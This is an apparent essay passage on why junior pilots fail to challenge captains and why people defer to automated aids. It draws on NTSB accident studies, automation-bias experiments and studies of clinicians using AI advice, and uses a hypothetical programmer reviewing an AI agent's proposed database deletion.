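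In 1996, the first officer of a Continental Airlines flight into Houston asked for a go-around. The captain refused without discussion, and the first officer did not press the request. The aircraft landed with its wheels up, and 12 of the 87 people aboard had minor injuries.

### Silence in 37 accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the board had attributed at least partly to the crew. Of the 302 errors it identified, 70 were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70 cases, the board considered the unchallenged error a cause of the accident.

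| Type of error | Errors | Known to have gone unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Other | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| **All** | 232 | 70 | 30% |

Crews failed to challenge bad decisions far more often than procedural slips. The shares are minimums, because investigators recorded a failure to challenge only when they had enough evidence for it, and sometimes recorded one failure for several similar errors. Crews may also have failed to challenge some of the other 23 bad decisions.

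Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act. The NTSB suggests that these are hard to challenge because there is nothing visible to point to and no clear moment to speak. If a captain forgets to switch on the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to radar, the first officer can point to the switch with little risk of an argument. But a captain who has not gone around (abandoned the landing) could still do so in the next few seconds, so the first officer may wait in the hope that he will. The decision is also the captain's to make, so questioning it can look like questioning his authority.

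Investigators couldn't tell whether the silent crew members had noticed the errors. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), which summarises the study, explains that a mistake in perception or reasoning "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage". Some of the 70 failures must have been lapses of attention and others deference, but the proportions are unknown.

### What accidents can't show

The study covers only flights that ended badly, so it cannot show how much silence raises the risk of an accident. That would require the same counts from flights that landed safely, where silence is also common. Across the 60 ordinary flights described in the previous section, nobody corrected or mentioned most of the deviations.

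Accident files also leave out successful challenges. Suppose first officers stopped nine out of ten dangerous decisions by captains. Most of those nine flights would land normally and nobody would investigate them, while the tenth might crash. Someone who read only the files could conclude that first officers hardly ever speak up.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, because pilots usually take turns. Captains may choose to fly in bad weather, or take over when something goes wrong, which would inflate the figure. The NTSB looked separately at the 15 accidents least likely to have this bias, and the captain was flying in 13 of them. If captains flew half the time, they would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents by chance about once in 270 samples.

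The NTSB still declined, rightly, to draw a conclusion from this. First officers may challenge captains less than captains challenge them, but captains may also make worse decisions when they are flying, because part of their attention is on the controls. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying. The investigators could not compare the two arrangements because the first officer was flying in too few of the accidents.

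The NTSB found that in 7 of 16 accidents with records, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. As a rough comparison, crew schedules at four airlines implied that this was true of only about 3% to 11% of ordinary flights. A first officer who has just met the captain doesn't know how he takes criticism, which may discourage her from speaking. New crews may also coordinate less well. On the 60 observed flights, pilots on their first day together made more deviations of their own, so familiarity affects more than the willingness to challenge.

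### Captains and first officers on ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman provide the comparison by rank that the accident files lack. Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of first officers' deviations, while first officers who were monitoring pointed out 12.1% of captains' deviations. The difference is statistically significant but, as in the accident study, ambiguous, because captains usually have more experience and so may notice more.

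Rank may not be the whole explanation. The flying pilot can also correct the monitoring pilot, for instance by mentioning a missing callout. In the same observations, first officers who were flying responded to 8.5% of the captain's deviations, and captains who were flying responded to 6.2% of the first officer's. If first officers were simply afraid to correct captains, their rate should have been lower here too. Perhaps reminding a captain of a callout feels less like criticism than telling him he is flying too fast.

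The rates also put a rough limit on what more assertiveness could achieve. First officers let 88% of captains' deviations pass, but captains, who have no superior in the cockpit to fear, still let 72% of first officers' deviations pass. If training made first officers as likely to correct a colleague as captains are, nearly three quarters of the deviations would still go uncorrected. Some of this silence is sensible, since many deviations were trivial. Dismukes and Berman point out that a first officer who mentions every small lapse may make the cockpit tense, and that a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from talking openly.

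The limit applies to everyday deviations. Rank may matter more for the rare decisions on which a flight depends, as the accident study suggests.

### Three explanations

Some people notice an error and stay silent to avoid giving offence. In a 1983 study of 249 British airline pilots that the NTSB cites, nearly 40% of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deference to the captain's experience and authority. This is better evidence of silence than the accident files, because these pilots knew they had been worried. The figure doesn't show how often they stayed silent, since a pilot who did so twice in a career would count the same as one who did so every week.

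Others may stop believing that they have seen an error. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) gave student aviators descriptions of two colleagues that were identical except that one was labelled a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on everything they were asked about, including intelligence and teaching ability, which has little to do with rank in a cockpit. Milanovich and colleagues argue that people treat status as a sign of general competence. A junior pilot who does this will discount her own doubts before deciding whether to voice them.

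The students were judging people on paper, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is during a flight. But it fits what the Empire first officer said about the captain having a good reason. It also fits the observation that a first officer who defers to a captain may be assertive with someone more junior, which suggests the silence comes more from the situation than from a timid personality.

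Trusting the senior person is often reasonable. Suppose a captain makes the right choice between landing and going around 90% of the time, and a first officer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the captain is right about 79% of the time. But a challenge can be worthwhile even when the first officer is probably wrong. An unnecessary go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while an unsafe landing can kill everyone aboard, so a 21% chance that the captain is wrong is a strong reason to go around.

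Tarnow (2000), in *Towards the Zero Accident Goal*, offers a third explanation, obedience. He compares the cockpit with psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In one version, 65% continued to the highest level, although people asked to predict the result had expected at most 1% to do so.

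*The Social Engineering Solution to Preventing the Murder in the Milgram Experiment* (Tarnow, 2008) includes the example of a Northwest Airlink aircraft that crashed on its approach to Hibbing, Minnesota, in December 1993, killing everyone aboard. The captain was intimidating and the first officer was a beginner. The first officer's only recorded challenge to the approach was to ask whether the captain was going to stay up high as long as he could. When the aircraft brushed the trees, the first officer was answering the captain's question about the radio signal that switches on the airport lights.

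This looks like obedience, but the task may also have taken the first officer's attention away from the altitude. The comparison with Milgram is closest when a captain gives an order, as the Empire captain did by saying no. Most of the unchallenged decisions in the accident study were failures to act, and a first officer can let those pass without being given an order.

Tarnow estimates that better monitoring and challenging by first officers might prevent up to 20% of all aircraft accidents. The figures in his source, the 1994 accident study, give a ceiling of about that size. The NTSB cited crew errors in 42% of US airline accidents in the period. In 51% of the 37 accidents the study examined closely, a failure to monitor or challenge followed the last error that caused the crash. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 22%. First officers could have prevented that many accidents only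 if the 37 were typical of the rest and a challenge would have come in time and worked in every case. Blaming obedience for those accidents also requires assuming that every silent pilot had noticed the error. The study supports none of these assumptions, so the 20% is best read as an upper limit on what speaking up could achieve, and it is weak evidence about obedience.

All three explanations can apply to the same person within a minute. The Empire first officer didn't want to offend the captain, then trusted his judgement, and then stayed silent after the captain had refused. Fear of offence is the best supported explanation, because pilots have reported it. The evidence on status beliefs is more indirect, and the case for obedience rests mostly on analogy.

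### How pilots word a challenge

First officers may speak up and still not get their meaning across. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed into the Potomac River after taking off from Washington with ice on its wings and a frozen sensor that made the engine power read too high. While the crew waited to take off, the first officer remarked on the ice several times but did not propose doing anything about it. During the takeoff run, he said the engine reading did not seem right. The captain said it was, and the first officer objected once more before adding, "Ah, maybe it is."

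In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a NASA-funded study, Fischer examined how common such wording is. She gave 157 pilots from three US airlines eight written scenarios in which the other pilot, who was flying, had made a mistake. The pilots wrote exactly what they would say. Captains read about mistakes by first officers, and first officers read about the same mistakes by captains.

In one scenario, the aircraft was heading towards a storm. A pilot could give a command ("Turn 30° right") or say what the crew needed to do ("I think we need to deviate right about now"). The least direct option was a hint, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which mentioned the storm on the radar but left the other pilot to work out that the aircraft should turn. Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers, who used hints about three times as often as captains.

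Both captains and first officers were more direct when the danger was greater. Among first officers, the share of direct requests rose from 24% to 47%, mainly because more of them said what the crew needed to do, but hints were still their most common choice. They hinted more when the situation was dangerous and the captain's mistake was embarrassing than when it was only dangerous, even though a misunderstanding does the most harm in dangerous situations.

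The difference between ranks was smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries. In one group, the first officers switched mostly to commands when the risk was high, so the habit isn't inevitable. In a smaller comparison of male and female US pilots, rank predicted how they spoke. Gender made little difference, though women more often gave a reason for a direct request.

Fischer also asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had made the mistakes and to rate how well different wordings would work on them. Both captains and first officers preferred "we need to" statements to commands, even in dangerous situations, and gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason. Captains also rated hints from first officers above commands from first officers.

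That last result is little reason to rely on hints. The top rating was for wording that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", so the pilots were partly rating tact. They also knew they had made a mistake, which a captain in the air may not know. An earlier analysis of real cockpit conversations, which Fischer cites, found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect. What captains did in the cockpit is better evidence here than the wording they said they preferred. Both findings best support a statement such as "We're too slow. We need to go around", which is clear about the action without sounding like an order.

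These replies are also only first attempts, since pilots wrote one per scenario and nobody then told them they were wrong. A first officer who begins with a hint may become more direct if the captain ignores it, or may give up, as the Air Florida first officer did.

### Training and rules for speaking up

Crew resource management is meant to help at several of these steps, by teaching juniors to speak and captains to listen. We can't tell from the 37 accidents whether it worked, because when the NTSB looked at whether crew members had taken a classroom course in it, more than 90% of the answers were the same, which left too few pilots to compare. The NTSB also quotes an FAA warning, based on research with NASA, that attitudes improve after a first course but tend to slip back without refresher training. Even a lasting improvement in attitudes would be weak evidence that the training works,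 because the Empire first officer already knew what she ought to do.

Her two-day training course included only two slides on raising a concern and persisting until the crew had clearly settled it. She could not remember whether the course had covered assertiveness, and she had not practised it in a role-play. The NTSB asked the FAA to require role-play exercises in which first officers practise raising concerns and captains practise leading in a way that supports them. Practice probably helps more than slides, but we can't tell how much from one accident after poor training.

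Training only the junior person may backfire. Milanovich and colleagues warn that a senior listener can take a junior's assertive words as a breach of their relationship instead of as information, and cite a case in which assertiveness produced more hostility. This is a good reason to train captains in the same sessions.

In 1994 the NTSB suggested a more demanding simulator exercise, in which the flying pilot makes a deliberate mistake. If a crew only flies a difficult route, the flying pilot may make no mistakes for the other pilot to challenge. An airline that used planted mistakes could also count how many its first officers challenged before and after training, which would be more informative than a questionnaire about attitudes.

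A two-challenge rule takes some of the decision away from the junior pilot by setting in advance when to act, which makes taking over less of a personal affront. In the FAA's example, the monitoring pilot takes the controls after two challenges bring no response. This works well if the captain has fainted or is too absorbed to hear. But it would not have applied to the Empire flight, where the first officer asked once and the captain answered. At Tenerife the flight engineer asked twice, and the captain's answer was emphatic and wrong. To cover these accidents, the rule would have to require a correct response, such as a go-around.

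Graded assertiveness scripts set out what to say or do at each stage, for example raising a concern, then making a proposal, then giving a warning, then acting. The Empire first officer might have said "The stick shaker is going off", then "We need to go around", and then announced the go-around and started it. A script gives the speaker a next step after a refusal, which is where both she and the Air Florida first officer stopped. Going through every stage takes time, however. At 500 feet, the Empire aircraft was descending fast enough to reach the ground in about 15 seconds, so she would have had to start near the final stage.

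These rules and scripts address real points of failure, but the reasoning behind them is stronger than the evidence from these accidents. An accident report can show where a script might have helped, and pilots' ratings can show which words they prefer, but neither measures how often a junior who follows the script gets a captain to change a decision.

### When the senior party is a machine or a manager

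An AI agent has no rank, so the programmer has no reason to hint at an error instead of stating it, and she can refuse a permission prompt without persuading the agent. She also doesn't have to decide when to object, because the prompt requires an answer. If the agent runs without prompts, she must choose when to interrupt, and she may keep waiting for it to correct itself, as a first officer waits for a captain to abandon a landing.

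Status beliefs could carry over more easily, since they don't depend on politeness. If the agent has written excellent code all week, she may assume it also knows which accounts the firm still needs, just as the student aviators assumed a pilot would be a better teacher. When it proposes something odd, she may think it must have a good reason. This extrapolates from how people judge other people, and trust in machines also has causes unrelated to rank.

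The agent's request has little of the authority that Milgram's experimenter had, but her employer may give it some. Suppose her manager chose the agent, has praised it to the directors and wants the clean-up finished by the evening. If she refuses the deletion, she is also questioning the manager's decision to rely on the agent. She has the same reasons as a first officer to soften her challenge, and may say only that 1,140 seems like a lot of accounts. The manager can answer that the agent has been fine for months, which ends the conversation as effectively as the captain's "no". If she then approves the deletion, the log won't show her doubts.

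It would be clearer to say, "We need to stop this, because the prompt names the live database." The firm could also let any reviewer pause a deletion, without the manager's agreement, until someone has looked at the records. A pause usually does little harm, so the reviewer would not have to be sure that the agent was wrong. But the Empire first officer had the authority to go around without asking, and she still asked. So the manager would have to make it clear that using the rule won't hurt anyone's career, preferably by thanking someone for a pause that turned out to be unnecessary.

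## Why people defer to automated systems

Automation bias may lead a programmer to approve a wrong command because her agent proposed it, even though she has no reason to fear the agent. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from experiments that gave people accurate instruments and an automated aid that was occasionally wrong.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known of these experiments with 80 students. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when a gauge moved into its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They had to respond to 100 of these events over about an hour of simulated flying.

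Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. The report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six would make it 59%. Both figures are far below the 97% for students without the aid.

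Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7% of all events, compared with 83.7% for those without it. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 where the aid was right, and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

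The scoring also affects the comparison. Pressing any button counted as noticing on the six unannounced events, while only the correct response counted on the other events. Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six but responded correctly to only about 82% of the 88. Part of the aid's benefit may therefore have come from telling students which button to press rather than helping them notice an event.

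### Whether people look at the evidence

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and trusted the aid more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios that included the information from both sources. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down. They knew, for example, that the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

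The bias disappeared when participants were told how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01 in the aircraft scenario, −0.01 in a car scenario and 0.04 in a nuclear reactor scenario. In the aircraft scenario, students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the first experiment had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and then discounting them.

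In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source recommended action. Skitka calls this an action bias. But the action was to stop the car or shut down the reactor, so caution could also explain their choices. The preference for stopping the car disappeared when students imagined being in an unsafe neighbourhood, where stopping was risky. A preference for action may still have added to the commission errors in the first experiment, because the aid's wrong instructions were always to act, often when the gauges showed that no action was needed.

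The decision is easier in a written scenario than at work, since the student has both readings on the page and nothing else to do. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave engineering students a demanding task: supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed faults. To check a diagnosis, the students had to click on hidden readings, so the software could log each one they opened.

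In the second of two experiments, 88 students worked with an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

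Skitka's conclusion needs a small amendment, because some people open the right reading and still don't take it in. The captain who answered "On" while looking at a switch that was off made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the conflicting readings, while those who missed it spent no extra time. The numbers are small, but few students seem to have knowingly overruled the evidence.

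### What makes people stop looking

One explanation is that following the machine saves effort. In that first experiment, students with the most automated version of the aid skipped checks mainly for complex faults, where checking meant trying a control and watching the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to verify. In Skitka's experiment, though, students with the aid reported putting in as much effort as the others and did no better with the joystick, so they didn't notice any effort they saved or use it to fly better.

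The students with the aid seem to have shifted their attention away from the gauges because they expected an announcement. Divided attention must also play a part, since nobody can follow a moving target and watch every gauge at once. But it doesn't fully explain the errors, because the students without the aid had the same joystick task and missed almost nothing.

People may also defer because they believe the machine is better than they are. Skitka's students underestimated the aid, thinking it gave notice of 81% of events when it gave notice of 94%. But those who believed more strongly that it made them accurate committed more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match) and more commission errors (0.59). Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. One passage in the report has this backwards, but the correlations are clear.

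People's stated trust in an automated aid is a poor guide to whether they check it. Half of the 88 students in the life-support study had seen the aid fail once at the start. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. In the longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure and mostly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but checking did not decline as trust returned. The students who had seen the failure still opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among those who had not.

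Some people may hand over responsibility along with the task. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66, the highest she reports. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids, particularly military ones, could erode users' sense of moral responsibility. However, Skitka's students answered these questions after the session, and those who had followed the aid throughout might well have decided only afterwards that it had been in charge.

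A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this more directly by telling some students that they would be held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. These students checked more, made fewer errors of both kinds, and took no longer to respond.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers told half of the pilots that they would be monitored and asked afterwards to justify how they had used the automation. They told the others that the data-collection computer had broken down, and pointed the camera away. The two groups did not differ significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and missed fewer of its failures, whichever group they were in.

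Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an interview with a researcher may have added little to their sense of accountability. Conscientiousness may also explain the link between feeling accountable and checking, since a conscientious pilot would probably do both. The student experiment is better evidence that accountability causes checking. The pilot study suggests that an employer can't make people feel accountable just by announcing that someone is watching.

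In the study of pilots, the more experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias. The design of the aid also matters. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with no aid, and fewer with an inaccurate one. The drop was larger when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus and Boeing cockpits and also conclude that interfaces contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots.

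Of these explanations, reduced attention has the best support, because the software recorded it directly. People may pay less attention to save effort or because they expect an announcement. The evidence on beliefs and responsibility is mostly correlational, although the accountability experiment with students suggests that responsibility matters.

### How this differs from deference to rank

Many first officers who stayed silent knew they were worried, as the British pilots in the 1983 survey said, but most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis did not know that anything was wrong. A script for speaking up helps a first officer voice a doubt she already has. It does not help a programmer who has no doubt, because she first needs a reason to open the database.

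Rank and automation affect people more similarly when they do notice a conflict, because they may assume that the captain or the agent has a good reason. The evidence for this kind of belief is stronger for rank. Student aviators rated a "pilot" above an identically described "copilot", whereas Skitka's students, who knew how reliable each source was, did not favor the computer for being a computer.

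Her students could settle any disagreement by checking a gauge they knew was accurate. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about a diagnosis usually has no equally reliable check. She has to compare its answer with her own judgement, which she knows is fallible, and the system may offer persuasive reasons. This is more like disagreeing with a senior colleague, and she may give up a correct answer after thinking about it.

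### Doctors who get wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

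The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table covers cases where either the doctor's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Took the system's answer when it was right | Kept own answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
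| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when no source did. These doctors had just been asked to judge the evidence, so they were not ignoring it. They may have misread a source, or the source may have fitted the wrong answer well.

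Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, so the questions themselves may partly explain the difference. A wrong answer with a plausible source probably comes up more often on a hard question, where the doctor was also less sure. The counts are also small. But the gap between 35% and 92% is wide enough that it very likely matters whether a source seems to support the answer, which should concern anyone who relies on an agent's explanation to judge its command.

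Studies of other diagnostic aids also find that wrong advice does harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, unlike among the pilots, but even the very experienced radiologists were misled by wrong suggestions.

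In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI aid were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was not. Deference may not explain all of this gap, because cases that mislead the system may also be harder for people. Comparisons with people who had no advice avoid this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites such a comparison, in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than without advice.

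Explaining an AI's advice doesn't reliably keep people from following it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews research on AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of the advice.

Two pathology studies from 2026 differ widely on how much harm deferring to AI does. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make them switch to a wrong answer more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

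*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI help. They were less accurate with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of these they had adopted a wrong AI answer. The AI was wrong in 120 of the observations, so the pathologists had few wrong answers to follow. The harm from deference depends on both how often the machine is wrong and how readily people follow it, so a low rate of harm doesn't show that the pathologists were vigilant.

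### When deferring is the right choice

People can also defer too little when the machine is right more often than they are. The counts from the dermatology study imply that the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors scored 82.6% with its help, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

The scepticism that helped doctors keep a correct answer 92% of the time when they saw no supporting source (see table) also led them to reject 33 of 50 correct answers from the system. Even without apparent support, the system was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only the doctor or the system was right, so a doctor with nothing else to go on should have followed it.

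Always following the system would still not have been the best policy. A reviewer who could always tell which of the two answers was right would have scored 94%, 6.5 points above the system alone. That is the most a reviewer could have added by choosing between the answers, but these doctors on average scored about five points below the system. The system used Llama-4 Scout, an open model much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a reviewer today would often have even less room to improve on the system's answers. On a larger set of similar questions, the same system running on GPT-5 scored 93%.

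In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage was not reflected in the answers of doctors who used it.

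*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors became more accurate whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But again, the doctors and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The formula for harmful overrides would predict this when the AI rarely errs and the reviewer rejects some of its correct answers.

All of these tests give the AI a written case whose facts someone has already collected and selected. On a ward, a doctor may notice that the patient is confused, or that the chart belongs to someone else. The tests are strong evidence for deferring to AI on what a given set of findings means, but weaker evidence for deferring to it on whether the findings are right.

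Aviation has a well-known example of people deferring too little to an automated system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems in the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

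The Boeing crew followed their system. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that their system was telling them to climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the automatic instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The crew had reasons other than distrust of the machine to follow the controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart. The German investigators also found that the rules on using the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. But the system was the better source here. It measured the other aircraft's position directly, and its instructions were for the two crews to move in opposite directions, which only worked if both complied. International rules now direct pilots to follow the system even when a controller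 says otherwise.

Over-reliance is harder to establish in a recent military case. During the 2026 war on Iran, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that US officials variously blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

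How much the programmer should defer to her agent depends on the question. The agent can probably judge better than she can whether a deletion command is written correctly, and if she rewrites it by hand she may introduce a mistake. But the agent can't take a colleague's audit into account unless someone has written about it where the agent can read it. If she approves the deletion because the agent is usually right, her firm makes the decision without the information that only she could have added.

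## Whether two people resist automation bias better than one

If the programmer approves a deletion because her agent is usually right, a second engineer reading the same prompt might still stop it. He may know about the colleague's audit or be more alert that day. But the prompt may reassure them both. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps, using the same kind of simulated flight as in their experiment with students working alone.

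### Alone or in pairs

In an experiment Skitka reported to NASA, 144 students worked as 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. The task and the warnings about the automated aid were the same as before. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

In each pair, one student was the pilot, who handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The copilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. The researchers also gave the copilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to imitate a real copilot's other duties.

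Each crew received one of three kinds of training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to check, that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

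On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Training made no significant difference to omission errors, but it did affect commission errors. Crews who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had only learned that they must check and 3.84 for those with the normal training.

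### What the missing effect can show

Skitka gives one average for all crews instead of separate ones for pairs and individuals, so the size of any gap is unknown. The earlier solo experiment allows a rough estimate of what this one could have detected. Students with the aid in that experiment missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Two such students would together miss about one of the six if their misses were independent, and about 1.7 with high dependence as the nuclear handbook defines it.

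Given how widely the crews' scores varied, comparing 48 individuals with 48 pairs would almost certainly have revealed the first improvement, but would have missed the second about half the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the second student was not an independent check, but it doesn't show that the student was useless. The nurses in the 2026 trial were about as dependent as the second case assumes, and their double-checks still caught more errors.

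The copilot also had little power to help. To prevent an omission error, the copilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the event and tell the pilot in time for the pilot to press the button. In the solo experiment, a gauge stayed in its red zone for only ten seconds. To prevent a commission error, the copilot had to object before the pilot pressed the button, and the pilot did not need the copilot's agreement. A second engineer has more power when the software won't run a command without their approval. The experiment is therefore a better test of having a busy colleague nearby than of requiring a second person's approval.

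Only four crews experienced each combination of crew size, training, prompt and flight order. This matters little for the comparison between pairs and individuals, which uses all 96 crews, but it leaves little chance of finding out, for example, whether the training helped pairs more than individuals.

The students were also not trained to work as a crew. NASA ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots in crews of two, and they showed automation bias too. But Skitka points out that the study had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it doesn't show whether one professional would make more of these errors than two.

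### Training about automation bias

The training that explained automation bias cut commission errors by about a third. The trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them and had just learned about this mistake.

It is less clear how much the explanation itself contributed, because these crews had also learned that they must check every instruction. The fairest comparison is with the crews who had learned only that. Skitka reports that the gap between these two groups, 2.59 against 3.31, was statistically significant. But with about 32 crews in each group, the averages and spreads in her report suggest that a gap of this size could easily be chance. The gap between 2.59 and 3.84 is much less likely to be chance, so the explanation and the requirement to check probably helped when combined.

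The training may have worked only on commission errors because those begin with an instruction from the aid. A student who has learned to distrust the aid can check the gauges when an instruction appears. To avoid an omission error, she has to keep watching the gauges without any prompt, and being taught about the danger doesn't increase the attention she has available for that.

The "Verify" prompt appeared at the right moment, but it appeared beside every instruction, so it gave no hint about which ones were wrong. An "Are you sure?" on every permission prompt has the same weakness. The experiment also doesn't show how long the training's effect would last, because the students flew in the same session as the training. The FAA warns that attitudes slip back after a first course in crew resource management, which is a reason to expect some fading.

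### Sharing the job of watching a machine

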